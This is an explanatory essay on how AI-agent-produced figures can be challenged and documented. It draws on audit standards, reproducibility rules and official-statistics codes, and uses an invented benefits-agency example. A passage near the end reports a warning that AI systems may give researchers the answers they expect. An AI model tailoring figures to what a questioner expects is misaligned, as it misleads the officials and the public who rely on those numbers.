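# What counts as an adequate account of how an AI-generated number was derived

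## The challenge to a number and the replies an AI agent can offer

An account of derivation is what a person or organisation offers to show how a particular number was produced. Usually it answers a request from someone with authority, such as an auditor, a legislator, a judge or a statistical office deciding whether to publish. The customs for answering such requests developed around figures that people compile, but AI agents now produce figures too. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and code. Readers can question a human analyst, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

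A dispute over US Social Security phone waits shows what a challenge to a number can involve, although a telephone system calculated the figure, not a language model. In July 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, announced that the average speed of answer on its national phone line had fallen to six minutes. A survey by Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff the month before had found waits of nearly an hour and 45 minutes. According to CNN's *Warren asks Social Security's inspector general to evaluate customer service* (2025), Warren wanted the agency's internal watchdog to find out how the commissioner was calculating the data and whether the public was getting accurate information.

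The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the monthly figures from the year's call records and found them accurate. Its report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), also explains how the agency defined the average. A caller who accepted the first offer of a callback was counted as having waited zero minutes. Over the fiscal year, 23.8 million callers took a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line. The published average for the year was 15 minutes, while the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes. About 25 million calls ended without service, and neither average includes the time those callers waited. Warren had also asked for a median, which the agency did not have.

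The Social Security Administration (2025) welcomed the audit as proof that its published metrics were accurate. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) used the same audit to argue that the average masks longer waits. The two readings are compatible because the auditors could reproduce the published result from the records, and the remaining dispute was over what counts as waiting.

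### An invented example

The case that follows is invented, and it serves as the standing example from here on. A benefits agency has an AI agent that answers questions about its caseload. Asked how processing times have changed, the agent reports that decisions took 18.4% longer in 2025 than in 2024. The agency's records hold the following:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 12,000 |
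| Mean duration, all cases | 50.0 days | 59.2 days |
| Median duration, all cases | 41 days | 44 days |
| Withdrawn cases, included above | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean duration of withdrawn cases | 10 days | 10 days |

The agent took the rise in the mean and divided it by the 2024 mean:

(59.2 − 50.0) / 50.0 = 9.2 / 50.0 = 0.184, or 18.4%.

The division is correct, but other defensible choices give different results from the same records. Suppose a member of the agency's oversight committee writes to ask how the agency obtained the figure. The member could be asking any of six things.

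1. Which data? The agent may have read the full case register, an extract from one regional office, or a table that somebody saved in November before the year was over.
2. Which definition? "Took longer" can refer to the mean or to the median. A withdrawn case may or may not count as a decision, and somebody has to say on which day the clock starts.
3. Which calculation? Here it is one subtraction and one division, but steps that nobody mentions usually come first, such as joining two tables or removing duplicate records.
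4. Who checked it? An official who read the sentence before it went out has done much less than one who went back to the register and worked the figure out again.
5. How wrong could it be? The records may contain errors, and the agent may get a certain share of such tasks wrong even when the records are good.
6. Why did the model give this answer? The committee member may want to know what led this model, given this request, to use the mean and to keep the withdrawn cases in.

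Real challenges tend to combine these questions. In November 2025 the consultancy Deloitte told the city council of Wellington, New Zealand, that it had 330 excess staff. According to Wong's news report *Mayor* (2026), it later emerged that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles, used employment data that were three years old, and costed every employee at a full-time salary whatever hours they worked, which overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. Council papers put a more accurate number at 284, without allowing for other assumptions that might be wrong. The mayor then said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report. Nobody has established that AI produced the figure of 330. Deloitte stood by its conclusions and said that a human has to sign off any analysis. That reply addresses the fourth question but doesn't answer the objections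 about data and calculation.

A challenge to a number should include a separate question about how large the error could be, because language models can make large errors. ProPublica examined an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office of the Trump administration, used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the tool overstated their value nearly a thousandfold. Experts consulted by ProPublica found that the model had not analysed the contracts' entire text. Two senators later cited the use of the tool in a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate its contract cancellations, ProPublica reported.

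Nobody needed to ask the sixth question about the telephone average, because the auditors had the call records and the formula, which together determined the result. A language model's answer also depends on the wording of the request, what the conversation already contains, what the model learned in training, and often a random draw among likely words. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested this by giving ChatGPT the same request 25 times. The request was for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries, using data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), a blog post on the paper, quotes the results. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request within one conversation, 17% when they opened a new conversation each time,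 and 14% when they loaded the publication itself.

### How an agent arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers fit billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to a very large body of writing, called the training data. The finished model can reproduce parts of that writing but does not store it in a form it can search.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it call other programs. A tool call is one request from the model to an outside program, together with the result. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. Retrieval is tool use in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps, each working on the previous one's output. A log is the time-ordered record of the agent's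 prompts, tool calls, results and final answer.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three financial analyst agents in a four-stage pipeline that makes these parts easy to see. Each stage leaves a structured record.

- In the first stage, the model writes up to six search queries, and a search program returns the five best-matching passages for each from a frozen collection of 2,163 documents from the American securities regulator's database.
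- The model then quotes each line it means to use.
- In the calculation stage it picks a scale for each fact (dollars or thousands of dollars, for instance) and a formula for each quantity the question asks for. Ordinary software evaluates the formula.
- Last, the model writes a short report with citations.

In this design, the model chooses what to calculate and which lines to use, but it never does the final arithmetic. Those choices can make the answer wrong in many ways, even when the arithmetic is correct.

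### Recalling, copying and computing

A model can recall a number from training, copy it from a retrieved source, or compute it with a tool. The finished sentence looks the same in all three cases. An agent can also combine these methods, for example by dividing a number it has just looked up by one it recalls from training.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, show that language models have memorised economic and financial data and can give exact values from before their training cutoff. A correct figure is therefore no proof that the model looked anything up. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested models at the Federal Reserve on historical American statistics and found that they recalled some recent figures precisely but older ones less well. The two errors they single out are blending a statistic's first published value with its later revisions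 and blending the values of neighbouring periods. Either error can be hard to notice, because it can produce a plausible number that no statistical office ever published.

A model with a search tool may still answer without using it. In one experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), two models with a Wikipedia search tool first decided, for each question, whether to search or answer directly. The model with ordinary training searched on 34 to 41% of questions, depending on the question set. The other, whose training had suppressed the recall of facts, searched on 47 to 56%.

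When an agent copies a number from a document, a challenger can open the document and check it. The digits may be right but refer to something else. Zhu and colleagues' test includes a question about how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 shares in total. Between 67.5 and 81.8% of each agent's failing claims either had the right digits attached to the wrong entity, concept, period, unit or scope, or came from correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) also warns that a figure relayed by an AI assistant may arrive without its reference period, its revision footnote or the name of the institution that produced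 it.

The IMF paper by Tebrake and colleagues proposes a stricter kind of copying, in which the model only translates the user's question into a structured query to an official agency's database. The database returns the published figure, so the model never has to produce a statistic itself.

When an agent computes a number, that number may not exist anywhere until the code runs, so a challenger has no published value to compare it with. The challenger then needs to know which inputs the agent used and which run produced the reported result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. Of the claims that lacked proper support, about four in five reported a value that was in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A search for the value anywhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of those misattributed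 numbers.

The benefits agency's agent computed its figure by querying the case database for the two years' durations and running a short program to calculate the means and the percentage change. The committee member, who has only the sentence about 18.4%, cannot tell whether the figure was computed this way or copied from an old press release.

### The replies on offer

The agency could answer the letter with any of seven kinds of account, or with several together.

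- A log of the agent's steps is a reply to the questions of which data and which calculation, and an evidence graph can add the links from the claim to the values beneath it.
- A citation names the document or table from which the number comes, and so addresses which data and, where the source defines its terms, which definition.
- A reproducible pipeline, meaning data and code that give the same result when someone runs them again, is offered in answer to which calculation, and an independent rerun also bears on who checked it.
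- A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports the spread of results, which addresses the definition and part of how wrong the figure could be.
- The model's own explanation is the text it writes when someone asks for its reasons, and its subject is why the model gave this answer.
- An influence function estimates how the model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight, and so approaches the same "why" through the training data.
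- A measured error rate comes from a validation study, a test of the system on cases with known answers, and addresses how wrong the figure could be.

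## What auditors accept as support for a figure

Auditors have written rules for deciding whether such replies are good enough. The rules govern audits of financial statements, so they don't bind the benefits agency when it reports a caseload statistic. But they address the committee member's problem of deciding whether to rely on a number without having seen how it was produced.

### What a stranger must be able to understand

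Most countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or a national version of them. ISA 230 covers the working papers in which auditors record what they did, and the UK version is issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the country's audit regulator. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires the papers to enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand the procedures performed, their results, and the auditor's conclusions on significant matters, including the main judgements made in reaching them. This reader is assumed to have practical experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry, so the papers need not explain accounting.

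In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* contains nearly the same test, which the PCAOB adapted in its original draft from the documentation standard for government audits. An amended version due to take effect on 15 December 2026 keeps the test.

Auditors must also record who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and which items they tested. An auditor who checked every 40th sales invoice has to note the starting invoice and the interval, so that someone else can find the same invoices. If evidence contradicts the auditor's conclusion on a significant matter, the auditor must keep it on file and record how they dealt with it. UK auditors have 60 days from the date of their report to complete the file, and US auditors have 14 days from the report's release. After that, they may not delete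 anything, but they may add material if they give a name, a date and a reason.

To meet this test, the file would need a dated copy of the case data, the agent's query, the name of whoever checked the result, and a note that "took longer" refers to the mean over all cases, including withdrawals. A printout of the agent's sentence about 18.4% is not enough.

### Testing the number itself

A well-kept file can describe a wrong number, so auditors test the number too. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists the procedures they can use.

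Inspection means examining records or physical assets. To check the 18.4% figure, an auditor might draw 60 cases from the register and compare their start and end dates with the original application forms and decision letters. Auditors give more weight to originals than to scans, and to evidence they obtain directly than to evidence they receive through someone else.

Recalculation is "checking the mathematical accuracy of information". The auditor multiplies 12,000 cases by 59.2 days and compares the product, 710,400 days, with the sum of the 2025 durations in the register. The same check on 2024 should give 500,000 days. Then the auditor repeats the subtraction and the division. Repeating only the final division would not reveal whether the agent took its two means from the wrong table.

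Reperformance is "the independent execution of procedures or controls" that the company's staff originally carried out. Here the agent did that work instead of staff. The auditor writes a new query on the register using only the agency's written definition. If the agency wrote no definition, the auditor has to guess. An auditor who leaves out the withdrawn cases gets means of 54.4 and 69.0 days, a rise of 26.8%. Neither the auditor's result nor the agency's contains an arithmetical mistake, and the auditor learns from the mismatch that the agency's account lacks a definition.

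Auditors can also question company staff, but under AS 1105 the answers are never sufficient evidence on their own. Watching someone do the work provides evidence only about the occasion watched, so an auditor who watches the agent answer the question once learns little about the run that produced the published figure.

### Figures with no record to check against

Some amounts in accounts are estimates, such as a bank's allowance for loans that borrowers will not repay. ISA 540 and its US counterpart, AS 2501, offer auditors three approaches to testing an estimate, which they can combine. The 18.4% would be an estimate if the agent had worked from the table saved in November and projected the rest of the year, but with a complete register it is not.

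- Testing the process means checking the data, the method and the assumptions behind the estimate. The auditor would ask whether the November table was complete and whether it was reasonable to assume that December's cases would take as long as earlier ones.
- An auditor can build an independent estimate, perhaps from a random sample of case files or from the durations of December cases in past years, and see how far it lies from 18.4%.
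- Later events may settle the matter. By January the register holds the full year, and the auditor can compare the projection with what happened.

Auditors can use the last two approaches to confirm or undermine a number without access to the model that produced it, which is valuable when a supplier will not provide that access. But if the auditor's own estimate comes out at 9% and the agent's does not, somebody still has to go through the agent's process to find out why they differ.

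### Changes to the rules on electronic evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, has been revising ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures together. In analytical procedures, auditors compare figures with what they would expect. Cohn (2026), in *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*, reported in August that the board had proposed revisions to three standards. The proposals are not binding, so auditors continue to work under the existing texts.

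In the United States, amendments to AS 1105 apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which for most companies means the 2026 accounts (PCAOB, 2025). A new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditor, such as purchase orders. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and what the company did to it before passing it on. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over how the company received, kept and processed it.

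An AI agent can easily become part of that processing. If the benefits agency received case dates from a contractor and its agent converted the date formats before calculating the figure, an auditor following .10A would want both the contractor's original file and the converted one.

### The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance that it described as the first of its kind from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance covers the AI tools that auditors use and contains little about figures that an audited company produces with AI. But an audit firm that uses such a tool must, like the benefits agency, defend output that none of its staff worked out by hand.

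The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories. The first is deficient output. The model may invent, omit or distort something, reason badly or contradict itself, or small errors may grow as they pass from one component to the next. The second is misuse of sound output. For example, an auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, then treat the result as a summary of all the contracts. The third is a non-compliant methodology, in which the firm's manual permits an approach that falls short of auditing standards, even when the tool works and staff follow instructions. The FRC notes that an AI procedure may cover every transaction and still give weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test of a sample would.

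The FRC proposes four groups of mitigation against deficient output: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review or oversight. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. For example, consistently good test results may justify a lighter review. Where staff write their own prompts, central testing is less useful and the review may need to be more extensive. This applies to the benefits agency, whose staff can ask the agent any question.

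On design, the FRC prefers computational tools to arithmetic by the model. The model should write code or another structured request, and a separate program should calculate the result. The FRC prefers this because language models are often weak at computation. Another reason, which would apply even if the model never made mistakes, is that an auditor can read and run the code. The agency's agent already works this way.

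Certification is how a firm satisfies itself that a tool works for a particular use. For ordinary software, a firm can examine the inputs and the program's logic as well as the results. With a language model, it usually cannot obtain the training data, and the supplier may not disclose how the components work. The FRC does not rule such models out, but it advises that firms may have to rely more on testing outputs. It suggests testing expected uses, edge cases, a diverse range of other cases, and cases chosen to expose known faults such as overconfidence. A firm may need to certify the tool again when an update materially changes its performance, when staff want to use it for a materially different task, or after some time has passed.

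The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools, using information that the firms supplied in 2024. All six tested whether tools gave reliable results, for example by comparing expected with actual output or by reviewing the code. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, and none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. One firm required recertification at least every three years. The others typically waited until a tool changed, so they could miss a change if a supplier altered a hosted model without telling its customers.

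### Two worked examples

In the first of the FRC's illustrative examples, an imaginary firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes. The firm's tool first splits the minutes into segments and gives each a stable identifier. The model then summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Its instructions are to include only what is in the minutes and to cite the identifiers for every part of the summary.

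The FRC expects the identifiers to make fabrication less likely, but their more dependable benefit is that a reviewer can go straight from a sentence to the passage it cites. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, and because of that safeguard it accepts less than perfect accuracy in testing. The agency could similarly give its data extract and each case in it a permanent reference, so that "12,000 cases" refers to 12,000 specific rows.

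In the other example, a tool scores a company's sales contracts to find those most likely to involve revenue errors. The model extracts passages and evaluates signs of risk, such as refund terms, and a computation component turns these evaluations into a score for each contract using weights set by specialists. Auditors then test the contracts above a threshold. They can see which risk indicators each contract showed and which passages the model cited, so they can explain how a score of, say, 70 came about, down to those passages. The explanation doesn't cover how the model evaluated each passage, for which the firm has test results and whatever reasons the model gives. Nobody reviews the classifications one by one, so the firm relies heavily on how well the tool extracted and evaluated content in testing.

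The FRC also suggests that an output may include the model's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before its answer, with references to the information it considered. This is meant to help prevent readers from misinterpreting the output. Auditors have reason to be careful with this text, because it may not reliably reflect what produced the answer, and they already treat an author's explanation of their work only as an aid to reading the evidence.

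### What to write down about the tool

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) separates what a firm should document centrally from what belongs in the file of a particular audit. The central records include the choice of model, the tests it passed and the history of approved versions. In the audit file, the FRC looks for the tool's purpose, the versions of the tool and model, any settings the audit team changed, the data or prompts the team entered, how it made sure the input was complete and accurate, and how it used the output. If a supplier updates its tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it knows the tool is still suitable.

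The FRC lets a team that has run a tool several times decide whether to document every run or only the last. Documenting only the last is risky when answers vary from run to run. Suppose the benefits agency's staff asked twice and the agent first reported a rise of 7.3%, using the medians. An auditor who discarded an inconsistent result like that on a significant matter would breach ISA 230, whatever the FRC's guidance allows.

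Tools must also be "appropriately explainable", by which the FRC means that users can understand a tool's behaviour well enough for the purpose. The FRC accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations of how inputs influence outputs, and doesn't require a description of a neural network's inner workings. If auditors use a language model for research and check all its output against the cited sources, they may need to document less about the tool, because the checking makes the use of AI matter less. By the same logic, an agency that has reperformed the 18.4% calculation from its own register has less need to explain the model.

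The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) has published mostly favourable reactions. In *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (2025), Ian Pay, the ICAEW's head of data analytics, called the first guidance a positive step but wanted more practical examples. Esther Mallowah, its head of technology policy, pointed out that the FRC suggests firms may rely on independent assurance when a supplier withholds information, but no such assurance reports were yet available for the large general-purpose models beneath many audit tools.

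The ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collected more specific reactions to the second guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, was disappointed that the guidance contained so little on automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine produces. The FRC mentions the bias in several places, but only briefly. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI in auditing comes as a feature of an existing product. Pay thought that smaller firms without specialist teams needed more help. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group that contributed to the guidance, said that anyone who wants data analysed needs a more rules-based tool alongside the AI.

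### Is "professional judgement" too vague?

The FRC leaves much to professional judgement, including how much confidence a given use requires and how many deficiencies a firm should tolerate in testing. Two firms could therefore test the same tool for the same use, find the same faults and reach opposite decisions, without either clearly breaking a rule. Someone judging the agency's reply might conclude that auditing offers no standard they can use.

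Auditors' discretion is mostly over how much evidence is enough. They have much less freedom over what they record, which includes the items tested, the names and dates, the contradictory evidence, and the basis for each significant judgement. A reviewer can check a file against that list and see what is missing. Goldman, Landes and Mayes describe a US audit in which the team had not documented its tests of a client's controls. The expert who reviewed the audit judged it materially nonconforming. The partner in charge objected that the team had done the tests and that this was enough to support its opinion. Goldman and colleagues reject that reading of the standards.

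The reply is weaker on error tolerance. The FRC does not say how many wrong answers make a tool fail, so a reviewer who finds a lax but properly documented threshold can only argue that it was unreasonable. Agents also create a problem that better records of human judgement will not solve. When the benefits agency's agent left the withdrawn cases in, perhaps no official noticed that there was a choice to make, in which case there was no professional judgement to document. Since the FRC holds people accountable for the result, an official would have to find that choice, decide whether to keep it, and sign the decision.

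An account of how a figure was derived is inadequate if a reviewer cannot repeat the work without asking its author. The agency can test this before it answers the letter by giving the file to an analyst in another department and asking for the percentage. If the analyst has to ask whether withdrawn cases count, the file is inadequate, even if someone can answer and the analyst then arrives at 18.4%.

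## What statisticians accept as support for a figure

Auditors want to know whether somebody else can get the same number from the same records. Statisticians want to know that too, and whether a separate study would give a similar answer. They also expect whoever publishes a figure to say how far off it could be. Some statistical rules fit the benefits agency better than auditing standards do, because officials wrote them for government bodies that publish figures.

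### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Scientific fields used to define "reproducible" and "replicable" differently, sometimes in opposite ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which the US Congress requested, gives each word one meaning. A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It is replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, get consistent results.

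If an official reruns the agent's saved query on the saved copy of the case register and gets 18.4%, the official has reproduced the figure. To replicate it, the agency would need new data, for instance from a survey asking people who applied in each year how long they waited. That survey could easily give another answer, because applicants may count from the day they posted the form, while the register may count from the day a clerk opened it. A mismatch would not prove that the agency had miscalculated. The National Academies point out that a single replication attempt, successful or not, does not settle whether the original result was correct.

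Expectations for reproduction are stricter. With the same data and code, a second researcher should in many cases get exactly the same numbers, though for some kinds of computation, results within an accepted range are enough. Where a step involves chance and nobody can repeat it exactly, the National Academies recommend keeping its output. For an AI agent, that output includes the query it wrote. A second run of the model may produce a different query, but anyone with access to the register can rerun the first.

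Statisticians treat reproducibility as a minimum requirement because a faulty calculation is as repeatable as a sound one. Suppose the agent's query joined the case register to a table of letters, counting each case once for every letter the agency sent. Slow cases tend to generate more letters, so the mean would be too high, and every rerun would give the same result. A failed reproduction is more informative, because if nobody can get the number from the stated data and method, either the description is incomplete or the number is wrong. There is little point in arguing about definitions until that is resolved.

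### How often published results can be reproduced

Many journals now require authors to share their data and code. *Management Science*, a leading business journal, introduced such a rule in 2019, with some exceptions. For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 700 reviewers to try to reproduce nearly 500 of the journal's articles from before and after the change. When reviewers had the data and suitable hardware and software, they fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of the articles published under the new rule. But for 29% of articles, they could not get some or all of the data, and the success rate across all articles was 68%. Among articles from before the rule that came with replication materials, the rate was 55%.

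Those rates are high by past standards. The National Academies found that several systematic attempts to reproduce results in other fields had failed more than half the time, mostly because the original researchers gave too little detail about their data, code and workflow. In the management journal, the other causes of failure included missing code, errors that reviewers could not fix and poor documentation.

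The gap between 95% and 68% matters to the benefits agency because its case files are confidential. Even if the agency's query works, a committee member without access to the register cannot run it.

### The American rule for influential figures

The US government has had a reproducibility rule for its own figures since 2002. The Information Quality Act, a short section of a spending law, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, to write guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies publish. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) set the strictest requirements for "influential" scientific, financial or statistical information, meaning information that has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions.

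Such information must be substantially reproducible, meaning that an independent analysis of the same data with identical methods would give similar results, "subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision or error". The more important the figure's effects, the less imprecision agencies may tolerate, but OMB set no percentages. It also decided against requiring independent confirmation of results, because an agency's analysis of a proposed regulation is often the only formal one.

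The test calls for "identical methods", so a different result from a different method does not show that a figure fails. If the benefits agency were federal, an outside analyst could not show that its 18.4% fails by getting 26.8% with withdrawals left out. The analyst would have a stronger complaint if the agency had never disclosed that it counted withdrawals, since federal agencies must be open about their data and methods.

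When confidentiality prevents the public from seeing the data, an agency must still disclose its sources, methods and assumptions. It must also apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. One such check is to rerun the calculation with other defensible choices.

Vought (2019) updated the guidelines in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a memorandum he wrote as OMB's acting director. Under the memorandum, agencies should publish the specialised computer code behind an analysis where law and policy allow. They should also explore tiered access, in which the public gets a less detailed version of a dataset and authorised researchers see more. For results from a statistical model or machine learning to be reproducible, agencies must at least be open about the methods, design parameters, equations or algorithms, and assumptions. A footnote extends the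 guidelines to future forms of AI that agencies use to create published information.

An agency can publish a database query that its model wrote, but it cannot describe the algorithm a commercial language model used to calculate a percentage without tools.

The guidelines do not cover press releases or correspondence with individuals, a gap that matters for AI-generated answers. They would cover the 18.4% if a federal agency published it in a statistical table on its website, but not if the agency gave it only in a letter.

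The rules may change again. The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2026) would give OMB a year from enactment to update the guidelines. It passed the U.S. House of Representatives on 24 February 2026 and reached the Senate the next day, the latest step listed in Legisletter's *H.R. 6329*. A May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" also tells agencies to publish the data, models and, where applicable, source code behind scientific information with substantial effects, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era* (2025). Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, object that agencies have used the order to justify removing scientific information from public view. If they are right, officials can use transparency requirements to remove inconvenient figures as well as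 to support sound ones.

### Asking an American agency for a correction

Suppose an association of claimants thinks the 18.4% on a federal agency's website is wrong. The Information Quality Act gives affected people a way to ask for a correction.

1. The association sends the agency a request for correction, explaining how the figure falls short of the guidelines. At the National Institutes of Health, whose rules the Center for Effective Government's *Agencies Finalize Data Quality Guidelines* quotes, the person asking bears the burden of proof, both that a correction is necessary and that the proposed correction is the right one.
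2. The agency has at most 120 days to reply unless the association agrees to wait longer. It should answer the arguments about data quality point by point and set out the data, the methods and its reasons for choosing them. It should not argue about policy. OMB sees the draft before the association does.
3. If the association disagrees with the reply, it can ask for reconsideration. Under Vought's memorandum, the people who handle the appeal must not have worked on the first reply, and they should be senior enough to overrule those who did.

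The agency can reject requests made in bad faith or without justification, and it need only correct as much as it considers appropriate.

An agency that had relied on an AI agent without reviewing its choices would find the second step awkward. It would have to give a reason for using the mean and keeping the withdrawn cases, and "the agent did it that way" describes what happened without justifying it.

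Agencies do not always keep to the timetable. Vought wrote that they frequently extended their own deadlines and took a year or more to give a substantive answer. After the 120-day limit took effect, *CEI Letter to OMB*, from the advocacy group the Competitive Enterprise Institute, complained that two agencies had not complied with the new memorandum when handling the group's requests.

### The British code and its regulator

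The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) regulates government statistics in the UK. It maintains the code that producers of official statistics must follow, and it can withdraw the "accredited" label from statistics that stop complying. The current edition, the OSR's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (October 2025), contains ten standards under the headings of trustworthiness, quality and value. One required practice is to "ensure statistics are reproducible".

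The new edition also sets standards for how public bodies use numbers outside statistical publications, including in press releases, social media posts, speeches and interviews. Public bodies should say where a figure comes from and, if it was unpublished, publish it as soon as possible, ideally the same day. These standards would cover the benefits agency's sentence about 18.4% even if it appeared only in a press release, whereas the American guidelines exclude press releases.

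Anyone can complain to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) by email or letter. OSR's *Raise an issue* recommends giving the date of the claim, a link to it and the aspect of concern, and encourages people to speak to the producer first. OSR aims to acknowledge a complaint within one working day. It checks whether the matter is in scope and how urgent it is, usually contacts the producer or politician involved, reaches a judgement and tells the complainant the outcome. Between 2019 and July 2023, it closed half its cases within 17 days, while a tenth took more than 40. It investigated 167 cases in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026).

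Most of the Office for Statistics Regulation's interventions are private. Under *Our Interventions Policy*, its decision to publish one depends partly on how likely the public is to be misled on an issue of significant public interest.

Some complaints concern figures that nobody outside government can check. Robert Jenrick, then immigration minister, told Parliament that one in five Albanian adult male migrants claimed to be under 18. Research Live's *Concerns raised over transparency of Home Office statistics* reported that the fact-checkers Full Fact could not verify this because the Home Office had published no data on it. OSR's head wrote to the department that public access to the data behind such statements was important.

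OSR can also object to a correct number, because it considers a statement misleading if the wider statistical evidence would not support the impression it gives. Suppose a minister used the 18.4% figure to claim that the typical applicant now waits almost a fifth longer. The calculation would be correct, but the median, the better guide to the typical case, rose by only 7.3%.

### What statistical offices have said about AI

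The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) says producers who use AI should apply its code of practice as they would with any other statistical method or model. In June 2026, OSR's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* described AI use in official statistics as still limited and mostly confined to research, testing and administrative support, though nobody had a complete picture of it. OSR is rewriting its guidance on statistical models so that it clearly applies to AI and covers the need for human oversight and accountability for outputs. British government statisticians set up their own AI steering group at the start of 2026, and Lester's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics* describes a newer group that is collecting case studies and reviewing existing guidance.

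Statistical offices mostly report narrow uses of AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics has a tool that helps to code survey responses, or sort people's own words into standard categories. 林 (2026), in the news report *美國聯邦統計機構謹慎引進人工智慧 兼顧效率與公眾信任*, says that software previously coded about three in ten cases at the US Census Bureau and people coded the rest. Language models now save the bureau about 500,000 manual codings a year. In Finland, Hoffren (2026) writes in *Pohjoismaat kärjessä tilastotuotannon uudistamisessa* that automation and AI let statisticians concentrate on possible errors.

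In these examples, the model does one step of a process that statisticians designed, and the statisticians can check its work against a hand-coded sample. The benefits agency's agent chose a definition, wrote the query and drafted the sentence. OSR's principle covers that case, but its detailed guidance does not yet.

林 also reports a warning from Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, that AI systems may give researchers the answers they expect. An official who asks an agent "how much longer are decisions taking?" has suggested that they are taking longer. The record should therefore include the wording of the request as well as the query.

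### What has to accompany the number

The British code gives a good idea of what a statistician would expect to find next to the 18.4%.

Producers should use recognised definitions and explain any departure from them. A statistician would ask about the mean, the withdrawn cases, and whether "2025" refers to the year of application or the year of decision. If it is the year of application, some cases may still be open and have no final duration. Slow cases are more likely to be open, so the 2025 mean would be too low.

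**The source and its coverage.** Producers should explain where their data came from, why they chose that source and what its limitations are. The number of cases rose from 10,000 to 12,000. More people may have applied, or a regional office with slow cases may have joined the register in 2025. If an office joined, the mean time could rise even if no office took longer than before.

**Revisions.** Producers should release revisions and corrections openly and as soon as possible, and explain their nature and scale. They should also announce changes in method and, where possible, recalculate earlier years. If the agency leaves out withdrawn cases starting in 2026, it should republish the earlier means as 54.4 and 69.0 days. Otherwise readers will compare the 2026 mean with 59.2 and see a jump caused by the new definition.

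**A statement of uncertainty.** Where possible, producers should estimate the error in their figures, including bias. A figure calculated from a whole register has no sampling error, so the margin of error used in opinion polls doesn't apply. The figure could still be wrong because the register has wrong dates or missing cases, or because the agent misread the request.

The agency could put most of this in a short note:

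> Mean processing time rose from 50.0 days in 2024 to 59.2 days in 2025, an increase of 18.4%. The figures cover all cases closed in each year, including withdrawals, as recorded on 15 January 2026. Without withdrawals the increase is 26.8%. The median, including withdrawals, rose from 41 to 44 days.

The note leaves out how accurate the dates are and which checks staff carried out. The checks can go in a separate document, such as a quality assurance log. *Quality management approach in official statistics*, a UK government publication, encourages producers to complete one for every release.

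### Comparison with traceability in measurement

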